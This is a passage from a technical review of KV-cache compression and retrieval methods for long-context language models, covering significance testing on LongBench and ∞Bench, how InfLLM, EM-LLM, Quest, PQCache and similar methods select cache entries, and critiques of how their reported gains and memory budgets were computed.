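For GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k's average on all of LongBench, the standard error is at most 0.65 points. For the difference between two models with similar scores, tested on separate samples of questions, it would be at most about 0.9. Averages over smaller selections are less precise. The six-dataset QA average for Llama 3.1 8B has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, even if Dehghankar and Asudeh ran every item. In their main table, full attention and four of the five compression methods score between 40.6 and 41.8.

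These figures account only for the choice of questions within each dataset. They don't measure how a method would do on a different kind of task, no matter how many questions the suite has.

### Comparing two methods on the same items

Two memory methods normally answer the same questions, which makes small differences between them easier to detect. A hard question tends to be hard for both methods, so subtracting one score from the other on each question cancels much of the variation. A statistical test that ignores this pairing treats the shared variation as noise.

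Suppose method A gets 84% of 200 questions right and method B gets 81%. With separate samples of questions, the difference of 3 points would have a standard error of 3.8, and nobody could tell it from chance. With the same questions, the answer depends on how often the methods disagree. Here are two invented cases with identical scores:

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 162 | 142 |
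| Only A right | 6 | 26 |
| Only B right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 32 | 12 |
| Standard error of the difference | 1.2 points | 3.4 points |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the methods are equally good | 3% | 46% |

The last row comes from a sign test, which uses only the questions that exactly one method got right. If the methods were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss. Six out of six favoring the same method would be fairly unlikely, but 26 out of 46 would be quite ordinary. The published accuracies are 84 and 81 in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart from those figures alone.

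A paired bootstrap extends the idea to F1, ROUGE-L and whole-suite averages. It simulates new samples of questions by redrawing from the existing ones:

1. Save both methods' scores on every item, and check that the items and prompts match.
2. From each dataset of $n$ items, draw $n$ at random with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. Use the same draw for both methods.
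3. Calculate both methods' dataset scores from the drawn items, combine them with the chosen averaging rule, and subtract one average from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 differences and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval for the true difference. If the interval excludes zero, the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the lead.

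For En.QA and En.MC, the tester should draw whole novels with all their questions, because drawing single questions would make the interval too narrow. ∞Bench's English tasks share one set of novels, and En.Sum has only 103 items. If each of those is a different novel, En.QA's 351 questions concern only about 100 books. A method that loses an important chapter may then fail several questions at once.

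Testing each of the 21 datasets separately at a 5% threshold will produce about one "significant" difference on average, even if the methods are equally good. It is safer to choose the main comparison before looking at the results and use the separate datasets to explain its result.

All of this requires the score of each item, which published averages don't provide. Saving these scores during a run takes no extra effort, and releasing them also lets readers apply a different averaging rule.

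### MiniLongBench and what "redundant" means

The 237 items Huang and colleagues kept in MiniLongBench rank models almost as the full suite does. A score on 200 items is uncertain by a few points, but the models they ranked had scores that were far apart.

To choose the items, they turned the text of each one into a vector with an embedding model from OpenAI and reduced it to 10 numbers. They then adjusted these numbers to fit the results of 20 language models, using the formula

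$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves item } j)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-e_j\cdot\theta_i+\beta_j)}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a list of 10 numbers describing the model's abilities, $e_j$ describes which abilities the item draws on, and $\beta_j$ is the item's difficulty. The formula needs a pass or fail for each item, so the group converted F1 and similar scores using a cut-off that kept the total about the same. The final clustering used the fitted values of $e_j$ and $\beta_j$.

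A tester can score a new model by averaging its results on the 237 items, which gives a rank correlation of 0.95 with the full suite. The tester can also use those results to estimate $\theta$ for the model, then apply the formula to predict its results on all 4,750 items, which raises the correlation to 0.97.

In a ranking of 60 models, a correlation of 0.97 corresponds to a typical error of about four places. An error that small hardly matters when the models range from OPT-30B, an old model with a 2K window, to DeepSeek-V3.

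Huang and colleagues conclude that LongBench is highly redundant, partly because random subsets containing 1% to 5% of its items could rank models much as the full suite does. They drew 10,000 subsets at each size but analyzed only the 7,500 with the highest correlations, so the published spread leaves out the worst quarter. They reject random selection as too variable.

Many items separate strong models from weak ones in the same way, so they are redundant for ranking very different models. They are still useful for measuring small differences, because each one helps average out chance. Cutting 4,750 items to 237 at random would multiply standard errors by about 4.5. The limit of 0.65 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k would become 2.9, which is larger than the differences between many memory methods. Choosing the items carefully may reduce this increase, but Huang and colleagues give no standard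 errors for their version.

The predicted scores can also hide a fault. When scored directly, Qwen2.5-14B gets 0.01 out of 1 on the 49 code items, the lowest of the 19 models listed and far below the much older Llama 7B, at 0.57. The scorer probably failed to extract the code from its replies. The prediction formula gives it 0.66 because it does well on the other items. MiniLongBench's direct scores are therefore better for checking that an implementation works.

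## How InfLLM and EM-LLM work, and a check of their reported gains

InfLLM and EM-LLM are KV-retrieval methods that work on an existing model without training it. Their papers report averages on both LongBench and ∞Bench, and later papers use those averages as baselines. A few retrieval tasks account for most of the reported gains, so the averages are weak evidence of how well either method handles novels, summaries or code.

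### How InfLLM reads a long input

InfLLM lets a model read inputs far longer than its context window. According to Xiao and colleagues, models struggle with such inputs because they were not trained on such large distances between tokens, and because the many irrelevant tokens draw attention away from the relevant ones. InfLLM addresses both problems by having the model attend to only a small number of tokens at each step.

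The model reads the input in chunks of 512 tokens and then writes its answer one token at a time. At each of these steps, it can attend to the current tokens and three other groups:

- the first 128 tokens of the input, which usually include the instructions
- a local window of the 4K most recent tokens
- a few blocks from the text in between, which InfLLM selects again at every step.

The paper calls the tokens in between "evicted", but InfLLM keeps all their keys and values, so it is not an eviction method like H2O.

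Each block has 128 consecutive tokens. Comparing the current tokens with every key in every block would be slow, so InfLLM picks four representative tokens per block. It gives token $m$ the score

$$r_m=\frac{1}{l_L}\sum_{j=1}^{l_L} q_{m+j}\cdot k_m$$

where $k_m$ is the token's key, $q_{m+j}$ is the query of the token $j$ places later, and $l_L$ is the length of the local window. A token scores highly if its key matches the queries of the text that follows it. The four highest-scoring tokens represent the block.

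To select blocks for the current tokens $X$, InfLLM adds up the matches between their queries and the representative keys of each block $B$:

$$\text{sim}(X,B)=\sum_{i=1}^{l_X}\sum_{j=1}^{4} q_i\cdot k_{b_j}$$

Here $l_X$ is 512 while the model processes the input and 1 while it generates output, and $b_1$ to $b_4$ are the block's representative tokens. Each layer separately selects the blocks with the highest totals and includes all their tokens in attention. In a 100,000-token input, about 95,800 tokens lie outside the first 128 tokens and the local window. They form about 750 blocks, so each layer compares the current tokens with about 3,000 keys instead of 95,800.

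The number of selected blocks sets the token budget. On ∞Bench, Xiao and colleagues used 96 blocks with Mistral 7B, for a total of 16K tokens including the local window, and 32 blocks with Llama 3 8B, for a total of 8K.

InfLLM treats all tokens beyond the local window as if they were exactly $l_L$ tokens away, so the model never has to process a distance it was not trained on. This removes explicit information about the order of the distant blocks. Xiao and colleagues argue that the keys and values still encode this order, because the model computed them for each later passage with access to earlier ones. They tested this on 50 inputs of 64K tokens with two pass keys each, and the model always gave the pass keys in the right order. This test is easier than ∞Bench's questions about which of several similar meetings came second.

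Most blocks stay in CPU memory. The GPU holds the representative tokens, the blocks in use and a small cache of blocks that the model may need again soon. InfLLM ranks the cached blocks by the attention they have received, multiplying the old total by 0.1 at each step so that recent use counts most. According to the appendix, the cache holds 32 blocks, twice the number loaded per step, but that ratio is correct only for the paper's smallest budget. Anyone reimplementing InfLLM with a larger budget will need a larger cache.

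InfLLM also selects which earlier tokens to attend to during prefill, unlike the methods in Hwang's experiment. This lets it process inputs longer than the context window and reduces the computation needed to read them. Halfway through a 128K-token input, a token has 64K tokens before it, but with the Llama 3 settings it attends to only about 8K. But a poor selection during prefill can affect the keys and values that the model stores.

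### What InfLLM's ∞Bench average contains

Xiao and colleagues used seven of the 12 ∞Bench tasks: three retrieval tasks (PassKey, Number and KV) and four others (En.MC, En.QA, En.Sum and Math.Find). The table gives a separate average for each group. The NTK and SelfExtend methods rescale or reuse position numbers so that a model accepts longer inputs.

| Base model | Method | Window | Three retrieval tasks | Other four tasks | All seven |
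|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None, input shortened | 32K | 24.1 | 26.0 | 25.2 |
| | StreamingLLM | 32K | 19.2 | 23.2 | 21.5 |
| | H2O | 32K | 5.3 | 28.7 | 18.7 |
| | NTK | 128K | 68.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
| | SelfExtend | 128K | 71.9 | 24.5 | 44.8 |
| | InfLLM | 16K | 97.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | None, input shortened | 8K | 7.5 | 26.5 | 18.4 |
| | StreamingLLM | 8K | 5.7 | 24.2 | 16.3 |
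| | H2O | 8K | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| | SelfExtend | 128K | 66.7 | 16.4 | 38.0 |
| | InfLLM | 8K | 68.0 | 27.8 | 45.0 |

With Mistral, InfLLM leads H2O by 39 points overall, and all of that lead comes from the retrieval tasks. H2O is one point ahead on the other four tasks because it answers about ten more of the 229 En.MC questions correctly. This does not show that H2O is better at reading novels, but the table gives no reason to prefer InfLLM on these four tasks.

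With Llama 3, H2O fails on nearly every task, and it scores 0 even on En.MC. This is probably because of position numbers rather than a poor choice of tokens. H2O keeps the tokens' original positions, and in a 100,000-token input these go far beyond the 8K that Llama 3 was trained for. Xiao and colleagues say they expected H2O to do poorly for this reason. The comparison therefore shows that H2O cannot extend a context window, which it was not designed to do.

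The gains over a shortened input are also concentrated in retrieval. InfLLM raises Mistral's average by 32.5 points, but on the four non-retrieval tasks the average rises by less than 2 points for Mistral and little more than 1 for Llama 3. Unmodified Mistral scores 28.8 on PassKey, about what truncation to 32K tokens allows, while InfLLM finds every key. InfLLM does extend what the model can reach, but mainly for facts that stand out from their surroundings.

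Results on KV, where every pair looks alike, depend much more on the base model. InfLLM scores 96.8 on it with Mistral, 5.0 with Llama 3 and 0.6 with Vicuna, an older model with a 4K window. It still raises Vicuna's PassKey score from 5.1 to 99.2. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's internal vectors do not separate relevant from irrelevant text well enough in very long inputs. InfLLM searches with the model's own queries and keys, so weaknesses in them also affect its retrieval, and a high KV score with one base model does not reliably predict the score with another.

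### Ablations, memory and time

Xiao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of InfLLM and tested the results on three tasks with Mistral:

| Version | KV | Math.Find | En.QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete InfLLM | 96.8 | 25.7 | 15.7 |
| Block lookup only while writing the answer | 85.2 | 26.3 | 12.0 |
| No block lookup | 0.4 | 16.3 | 11.4 |
| Average key instead of representative tokens | 84.6 | 25.1 | 14.9 |

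Lookup while the model writes its answer is enough for most of the KV score, but it adds only 0.6 points on En.QA. Lookup while the model reads the input adds another 3.7 points on En.QA. This fits the idea that answering questions about a novel requires combining information during reading, whereas a KV question can be answered by finding one pair afterward.

The scores in the row without lookup are identical to those for LM-Infinite in the main results. LM-Infinite keeps the start of the input and a local window, as StreamingLLM does, and it ran with a 32K window. If the ablation reuses that run, it removes the lookup but also changes the size of the local window.

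Selecting more blocks improves results up to about 32 blocks. Using more representative tokens generally helps up to four per block, and eight do slightly worse. The best block size differs between tasks. A natural unit in KV is one pair, or about 60 tokens, and in Math.Find it is a single number. Xiao and colleagues concluded that fixed blocks were a weakness and suggested dividing the text dynamically, as EM-LLM does.

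The InfLLM paper compares the method's memory use and running time with those of a Llama 3 8B model that the company Gradient had trained further to read up to 1,048K tokens. Full attention on Gradient's model used 76.6 GB of GPU memory. InfLLM on the ordinary Llama 3 used 26.3 GB and took 34% less time. Full attention ran out of memory at 256K tokens, but InfLLM could process 1,024K on one GPU. InfLLM made no mistakes on PassKey inputs of up to that length, with 50 items tested per length.

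InfLLM's memory saving is as large as 66% only because the baseline used 76.6 GB. The weights of an 8B Llama model and its cache for 128K tokens take about 33 GB, so much of the 76.6 GB was probably working space. *SeKV* (Abaskohi, Carenini and colleagues, 2026) measured 43.9 GB for full attention with Llama 3.1 8B at 128K. Against that baseline, InfLLM's saving would be about 40%. InfLLM also saves only GPU memory, since the full cache stays in CPU memory.

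On KV, Gradient's model scores 23.2 with full attention and 55.8 with InfLLM, a difference of about 160 questions out of 500. The model's window covers the whole input, so truncation cannot explain the difference. For this model, attending to fewer tokens seems to have made the right pair easier to use.

### InfLLM on LongBench

Xiao and colleagues' LongBench table lists 16 datasets, but its averages leave out PassageCount. With Mistral and a 6K budget, InfLLM's published average is 41.90, and including PassageCount lowers it to 39.46. The omission does not change the order of the methods in the table, but it gives InfLLM an advantage of about 2.4 points when another group compares the published 41.90 with its own method's average over all 16 datasets.

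The table below includes both averages, along with EM-LLM's best result on Mistral. That paper gives no PassageCount score.

| System, with Mistral 7B | Budget | PassageRetrieval-en | Other 14 datasets | Published average, 15 | With PassageCount, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32K | 86.9 | 40.70 | 43.78 | 41.29 |
| StreamingLLM | 6K | 42.2 | 38.42 | 38.67 | 36.41 |
| InfLLM | 6K | 64.0 | 40.32 | 41.90 | 39.46 |
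| InfLLM | 12K | 87.4 | 40.93 | 44.02 | 41.46 |
| EM-LLM, best variant | 6K | 84.1 | 40.82 | 43.71 | – |

Mistral's 32K window holds almost every LongBench item, so the unmodified model is close to a full-context baseline. InfLLM's score with a 12K budget differs from that baseline by 0.24 points, which is too little to support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that InfLLM filters out noise. By the token counts given earlier, the average item is also shorter than 12K tokens in 10 of the 15 datasets, so InfLLM often had little or nothing to leave out.

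The 6K result is the better test of selection. InfLLM beats StreamingLLM by 3.2 points on average, and PassageRetrieval-en accounts for 1.5 of those points. InfLLM also gains 8.3 points on MultiFieldQA-en, 4.4 on HotpotQA and 4.2 on NarrativeQA, which all require evidence from the body of the input. These three gains are stronger evidence that the lookup works than anything in the ∞Bench table, because the tasks use ordinary documents and both methods had the same budget.

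With Llama 3 8B, InfLLM raises the average score to 46.95, from 44.73 when the input is shortened to 8K tokens. PassageRetrieval-en accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gain, and MultiFieldQA-en rises from 41.0 to 49.0. Two scores fall by a few points, 2WikiMultihopQA from 39.2 to 35.6 and RepoBench-P from 49.1 to 46.5.

### What EM-LLM changes

*Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul et al., 2024) introduced EM-LLM. The paper was published in 2025 as *Human-inspired Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*. EM-LLM keeps InfLLM's local window, initial tokens, representative tokens and shared position for distant text. Its main change is to replace the fixed 128-token blocks with "events" of varying length, modeled on how people divide experience into episodes.

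A new event can begin at a token that the model found hard to predict. The measure is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. EM-LLM marks token $x_t$ as a boundary if

$$-\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})>\mu+\gamma\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over a stretch of recent text, and $\gamma$ controls how unusual a token has to be. Suppose recent tokens have a mean surprise of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5. With $\gamma=1$ the threshold is 4.5, so a boundary falls at any token to which the model gave a probability below about 1.1%. The model computes these probabilities anyway, and the threshold adapts to texts that are predictable or unpredictable throughout.

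An optional second step, refinement, moves the boundaries so that tokens in the same event have similar keys. EM-LLM computes the similarity $A_{ij}$ between the keys of every two tokens in the local window, then tries each position between two neighbouring boundaries and keeps the best. One measure of "best" is modularity, which comes from the study of networks:

$$f=\frac{1}{4m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

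Here $d_i$ is the sum of token $i$'s similarities to the others, $m$ is the total similarity in the network, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two tokens are in the same event and 0 if not. The score is high when tokens within an event resemble each other more than would be expected from their overall similarities.

The third addition is a buffer for neighbouring events. When EM-LLM retrieves an event, it also puts the events just before and after it in a queue, and the model attends to these too. This could help when a passage makes sense only with the lines around it. But the buffer uses part of the budget for retrieved tokens, so the model gets fewer events that match the query directly. In the sample settings in the EM-LLM code repository, the buffer takes up 30% of the 2,048 retrieved tokens.

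The paper tests surprise alone, with refinement, with the buffer, and with both. On Mistral, InfLLM takes 1.40 seconds to process a 512-token chunk. Surprise alone raises this to 1.57 seconds, and adding refinement raises it to 2.27 seconds, 62% more than InfLLM. The buffer adds no measurable time.

Fountas and colleagues also found that surprise-based boundaries were closer than fixed or random ones to the boundaries that people marked in three short podcasts. This supports the analogy with human memory, but it does not show that such events are better units for answering questions. The benchmark scores are the relevant evidence for that.

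Event length is a confounding factor in those scores. The sample settings limit events to between 8 and 128 tokens, so an event is never longer than one of InfLLM's blocks and is usually shorter. At the same budget, EM-LLM can therefore retrieve more separate pieces of text, and it has more representative tokens to search. Some of its advantage could come from using smaller pieces rather than from where the boundaries fall. A run with fixed blocks of the same average length would separate the two effects, but the paper's task tables don't include one.

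### EM-LLM's gain on LongBench

On Mistral, EM-LLM's best variant averages 43.71, compared with 41.90 for InfLLM with the same 6K budget. About three-quarters of the gain comes from PassageRetrieval-en, where the score rises from 64.0 to 84.1. The average on the other 14 datasets rises by half a point.

Averaging by category would double EM-LLM's lead to 3.7 points, with 90% of it coming from PassageRetrieval-en. With PassageCount left out, PassageRetrieval-en is the only synthetic dataset, so it counts for a sixth of the score.

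The gain on PassageRetrieval-en is about 40 questions out of 200, which is large enough to take seriously, and all four variants score between 78.9 and 84.9. The start of a new passage is often hard to predict, so an event boundary may well fall there and keep the passage's number together with its opening words. InfLLM cuts the text into fixed blocks regardless of where passages begin. Still, EM-LLM only recovers accuracy lost with the small budget, since unmodified Mistral scores 86.9 and InfLLM reaches 87.4 with 12K tokens.

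With other base models the gains are smaller. The table shows the lowest and highest averages among EM-LLM's four variants.

| Suite | Base model | InfLLM | EM-LLM variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench, 15 datasets | Mistral 7B | 41.90 | 43.22 to 43.71 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 46.95 | 47.06 to 47.24 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.05 | 51.28 to 51.58 |
| | Phi-3 Mini | 34.46 | 35.22 to 35.46 |
| | Phi-3.5 Mini | 34.22 | 34.60 to 34.86 |
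| ∞Bench, 6 tasks | Mistral 7B | 65.78 | 65.20 to 66.16 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 50.31 | 48.81 to 49.00 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 64.00 | 65.23 to 66.69 |

Reporting the best of several variants on the test data inflates a score, because the top score is partly due to chance. The EM-LLM paper's main results use different variants for different base models. Fountas and colleagues also tried different values of $\gamma$ and different buffer sizes on LongBench with Mistral, so that result may also have benefited from tuning. Choosing one variant and one set of values on separate data, then running the test once, would have avoided this problem.

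Even so, choosing the best variant for each model does not by itself explain EM-LLM's lead on LongBench. All four variants beat InfLLM on all five base models, and the main results for Llama 3.1 do not use the variant with the highest average. But with the two Llama models, EM-LLM leads by only 0.1 to 0.5 points, while an average over these 15 datasets has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points. A paired test on the item scores could show whether those leads are larger than chance would produce.

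The InfLLM scores for Mistral and Llama 3 in the EM-LLM paper match Xiao and colleagues' published LongBench scores to two decimal places. They were probably copied, although a deterministic rerun of the same code could also reproduce them. If they were copied, a slight difference in prompts or software between the two groups could explain a lead of 0.1 points.

The EM-LLM paper calculates its average improvements by taking the best of the four variants separately for each task, so no single variant achieves them. For Llama 3 on LongBench, the reported average improvement over InfLLM is 1.62%, but the best single variant improves on InfLLM by 0.6%. The paper also reports gains of up to 40% on retrieval. That figure comes from Phi-3 Mini on PassageRetrieval-en, where the score rises from 7.5 to 10.5, or from about 15 correct answers to 21.

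### EM-LLM on ∞Bench

Fountas and colleagues used six ∞Bench tasks. They dropped En.QA and En.Sum from the seven that Xiao and colleagues used, and added Code.Debug. PassKey, Number and KV therefore make up half of the tasks in their average, and InfLLM and EM-LLM both score at least 99 on PassKey and Number with every base model. Because the task sets differ, the two papers' averages for InfLLM with Llama 3, 45.0 and 50.3, are not comparable.

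With Llama 3, all four EM-LLM variants do worse than InfLLM. The best variant scores 49.0, compared with 50.3 for InfLLM. Most of the gap comes from Math.Find, where InfLLM scores 23.7 and the variants score between 16.3 and 17.1. On the other five tasks, the methods are within half a point of each other. InfLLM's scores on five of the six tasks are the one-decimal figures from Xiao and colleagues' table, so the Math.Find gap may reflect a difference between the two groups' setups. Without rerunning both methods together, it would be unwise to attribute the gap to a weakness of event boundaries.

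On Code.Debug with Llama 3.1, InfLLM, all four EM-LLM variants and the paper's RAG system score exactly 22.59. That is 89 correct answers out of 394, slightly below chance but within the range of guessing. A model that always chose the same letter would get this score if that letter were correct 89 times. Unreadable answers are an unlikely cause, because six different systems would hardly fail on exactly the same number of items. The task therefore can't distinguish the methods with this base model, and including it only brings their averages closer together.

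EM-LLM's advantage is clearest on KV with Llama 3.1, where InfLLM scores 81.0 and the four EM-LLM variants score 96.8, 90.2, 95.4 and 95.2. Fountas and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and the smallest gain is 46 questions out of 500, far more than chance or the choice of variant could explain. The best score is 4.2 points above the 92.6 they report for the same model with its full context. For the variant that uses surprise alone, nearly all of the lead over InfLLM in the six-task average comes from KV.

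Shorter events may explain this gain too. A 128-token block holds about two KV pairs, and its four representative tokens may all fall in one pair, making the other hard to find. Shorter events would give each pair more representative tokens. On Mistral, where InfLLM already scores 95.6, EM-LLM's variants score between 92.2 and 99.0, and the variant that uses surprise alone scores lower than InfLLM.

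EM-LLM shows no consistent gain over InfLLM on En.MC, the only one of the six tasks that is about novels. With Llama 3.1, one variant beats InfLLM by 0.9 points, one ties and two do worse. With Mistral and Llama 3, all four variants score below it. Both papers' large improvements come from finding a single pair or passage, so someone whose application involves following a story has little reason to choose EM-LLM over the faster InfLLM.

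### Later runs and successors

Abaskohi and colleagues tested InfLLM on five base models while developing their own method, SeKV. They gave each method GPU space for 10% of the full cache and averaged the results over LongBench, ∞Bench, RULER and a needle test. InfLLM scored 52.3, ahead of H2O (42.7) and SnapKV (50.4) but behind three other KV-retrieval methods, Quest (55.2), RetroInfer (56.1) and ShadowKV (56.1). Full attention scored 62.9. Quest keeps its whole cache on the GPU, so it met the 10% limit only in the number of tokens it attended to.

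InfLLM beat H2O by 6 points on nine ∞Bench tasks in Abaskohi and colleagues' test, compared with 39 points on seven tasks in Xiao and colleagues' test. The base models explain much of the difference. All five models in Abaskohi and colleagues' test could handle 128K tokens, two of them after an extension, and longer inputs were cut to that length. H2O therefore did not have to handle positions the models had not been trained on. The 6-point gap is a better estimate of InfLLM's advantage over eviction on current models.

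The test also shows that InfLLM loses accuracy under real compression. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scores 45.2 on LongBench, against 50.4 for full attention. A 10% budget is only about 1,250 tokens for an average PassageRetrieval-en item, far less than the 6K or 12K used in the original experiments. Abaskohi and colleagues left out items too short for SeKV to meet the budget. They say this excluded about 33% of LongBench, but their table of item counts implies 15%.

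Their timing results are also less favourable than the original ones. On Qwen2.5 14B with 128K tokens, InfLLM takes 78 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 62 for full attention, because it moves about 150 MB from CPU to GPU at every step. Xiao and colleagues' 34% saving was for a complete run, in which reading the input takes much of the time. InfLLM is therefore best suited to long inputs with short answers, and could be slower than full attention when the answer is long.

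Abaskohi and colleagues ran the missing control on SeKV, which also divides text at surprising tokens. When they replaced these divisions with fixed ones of the same average length, accuracy fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points on *RULER* and the needle test. This suggests that where the boundaries fall matters, not only the length of the pieces. However, SeKV uses its divisions differently from EM-LLM and keeps the surprising tokens uncompressed, so the effect may differ in size in EM-LLM.

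*Compress, Gather, and Recompute* (Song, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2025) tested InfLLM on four ∞Bench tasks outside the retrieval group. InfLLM averaged 24.8 on one base model and 21.8 on another, while the paper's own method, REFORM, averaged 31.2 and 31.9. REFORM reads the input with a small cache, stores a compact vector for each token, finds the tokens most similar to the question, and runs the model again on just those tokens. It does not need to store the full cache, and it took 80% less time than InfLLM on 256K-token inputs. Developers of a rival method have less reason to tune InfLLM carefully, but the original table also shows that InfLLM's strength is not in these tasks.

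Some later comparisons copy scores instead of rerunning the methods, and this can go badly wrong. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-aware Probe-Query*, a paper by a different group from InfLLM's, present a KV-retrieval method called ActQKV. Their search gives more weight to the unusual tokens in each chunk, where InfLLM counts all 512 equally. They report 49.40 on LongBench with Llama 3 8B, against 47.24 for EM-LLM and 44.73 for "full context". Several entries in their tables do not mean what they appear to:

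- **The baseline is a shortened input.** The 44.73 is Xiao and colleagues' score for Llama 3 with its 8K window. ActQKV's lead of 4.67 points is over a model that never saw much of the longer inputs.
- **InfLLM's average leaves out a dataset.** The published 43.98 is the mean of 14 scores, without TREC. With TREC, as for ActQKV, it is 44.88.
- **RepoBench-P differs between sources.** ActQKV scores 61.9 on it and EM-LLM 44.9, which accounts for more than half of the difference between their averages. But StreamingLLM scores 63.0 in the same table, and 49.0 in the InfLLM paper with a larger budget. The likely cause is a different prompt or scorer.
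- **The KV scores conflict.** On ∞Bench, the *Activation-aware Probe-Query* tables give InfLLM 80.8 on KV with Llama 3 and EM-LLM 5.0. In the EM-LLM paper, both methods score about 5 with that model.

A reader of that last comparison would conclude that event boundaries ruin KV retrieval, when the two figures simply come from different experiments.

*Hierarchical Episodic Memory in LLMs via Multi-Scale Event Organization* (Benfeghoul et al., 2025), a follow-up to EM-LLM, sets event boundaries separately for each attention head, so different heads can divide the same text more or less finely. InfLLM-V2 (2025) loses the original's main convenience, which is that it needs no training. According to Abaskohi and colleagues, the base model must be adapted through training to select blocks, and the full cache stays on the GPU.

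## Comparing KV-cache methods under equal conditions

Llama 3.1 8B and most newer models can fit every LongBench item in their context window, so a memory method for such a model has a full-context baseline to match. The methods are compared by how little of the cache they need to match it. Papers measure that amount in different ways, and their setups also differ in how much of the input the model processes with ordinary attention before selection begins.

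### How six methods choose entries

The six methods here are all KV-retrieval methods, and they differ mainly in how they avoid scoring every key exactly.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Quest*, divide the cache into pages of 16 consecutive tokens. For each page, Quest stores the lowest value $m_c$ and the highest value $M_c$ that the keys take in each dimension $c$. No key in the page can then match a query $q$ better than

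$$U=\sum_{c=1}^{d}\max(q_c m_c,\;q_c M_c)$$

Quest reads the pages with the highest bounds. If a page holds two keys, (1, −2) and (3, 0), and the query is (2, −1), the keys score 4 and 6. The page's bound is 8, because it combines the best value in each dimension even when those values come from different keys. A page of unrelated keys can therefore score higher than any key in it. This may be why Quest scored 0 in Hwang's test on ∞Bench's KV task, where thousands of random identifiers produce similar bounds.

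*RetrievalAttention* (2024) links the keys in a graph. A search moves from key to key, towards neighbours that match the query better, so it scores only a small part of the cache. Graphs of this kind usually rely on queries resembling the stored vectors. Attention queries often don't resemble the keys, so the method uses queries from prefill to decide which keys to link.

MagicPIG hashes each key by recording which side of several random planes it is on. A common setting uses 150 hash tables with ten planes each. In each table, a key lands in the query's bucket only if the two are on the same side of all ten planes. On average, a key at 60 degrees to the query shares its bucket in 2.6 tables, and a key at 90 degrees does so in 0.15. MagicPIG attends to the keys that share a bucket with the query, so the number of tokens it uses varies.

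PQCache splits each key into parts and replaces each part with the index of the nearest vector in a small set of typical vectors. With two parts and 64 typical vectors for each, a key shrinks from 2,048 bits to 12. PQCache compares the query with the 128 typical vectors once, then scores each key by adding two of the results.

PQCache learns its typical vectors from the input, so they can fit badly once the model has written a long answer. Qi and colleagues designed ParisKV to avoid this. ParisKV scales every key to length 1, rotates it at random and splits it into 16 parts of eight dimensions. It assigns each part to one of 256 evenly spread directions that do not depend on the data. It then scores keys by how well their directions match the query, and ranks the top 5% to 10% again using four-bit copies of the keys. Only the top 100 keys from this second ranking are copied from CPU memory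 to the GPU.

Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RaBitQCache*, go further and keep one bit per dimension. They subtract the average key, scale the result to length 1, rotate it with a random matrix $R$ and record only the signs. If $\hat k$ and $\hat q$ are the key and query after centring and scaling, the estimate is

$$\hat q\cdot\hat k\approx\frac{b\cdot R\hat q}{b\cdot R\hat k},\qquad b=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathrm{sign}(R\hat k)$$

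RaBitQCache stores the denominator with each key to correct for the information lost by keeping only the signs. The estimate of each match is correct on average over random rotations, with an error on the order of $1/\sqrt d$. The method can therefore estimate the attention weights themselves, not only their order, and select the smallest set of tokens whose estimated weights add up to a target such as 95%. This set is larger for heads that spread their attention over more tokens. The guarantee applies to the matches but not to the attention weights, which depend exponentially on the matches. With a target of 95% on Llama 3.1 8B, the selected tokens carried 90.7% of the true attention.

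### Three meanings of "budget"

A token budget does not show how many tokens a method stores or where it stores them. The next table lists tokens attended to, tokens stored and memory used for Llama 3.1 8B with an input of 131,072 tokens, using settings from the papers. For contrast, the table also includes SnapKV and KIVI, which stores keys and values in fewer bits.

| Method | Tokens attended to per step | Tokens stored | GPU memory | CPU memory |
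|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | All | All | 16 GiB | – |
| SnapKV, 1,024 entries | 1,024 and the answer | 1,024 and the answer | 0.1 GiB | – |
| KIVI, 2 bits | All | All | About 3 GiB | – |
| Quest | Chosen pages | All | 17 GiB | – |
| RaBitQCache | Varies with the input | All | 0.6 GiB of codes, plus the cache if it stays there | Up to 16 GiB |
| ParisKV | 100, plus first and recent tokens | All | At least 2.5 GiB of codes | 16 GiB |
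| PQCache | 10% or 20% | All | Under 0.1 GiB of codes, plus recent tokens | 16 GiB |
| MagicPIG | Varies with the query | All | First and recent tokens | 16 GiB, plus about 6 GiB of hashes |
| RetrievalAttention | Fixed number, plus first and recent tokens | All | First and recent tokens | 16 GiB, plus the graph |

Quest and SnapKV can have the same reported budget of 1,024 tokens, but Quest needs more than 100 times as much GPU memory because it keeps the full cache and adds a gigabyte of bounds. Its advantage is that it reads less data. With 64K tokens of input and a budget of 4,096, Quest reads the equivalent of one-eighth of the full cache, with the bounds and the chosen pages each accounting for 1/16.

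Bit width can also overstate how much memory a method saves. Storing a 16-bit cache at two bits should shrink it eightfold. KIVI does this but also stores scaling factors and keeps the latest tokens at full precision, and its measured reduction is about 5.3-fold.

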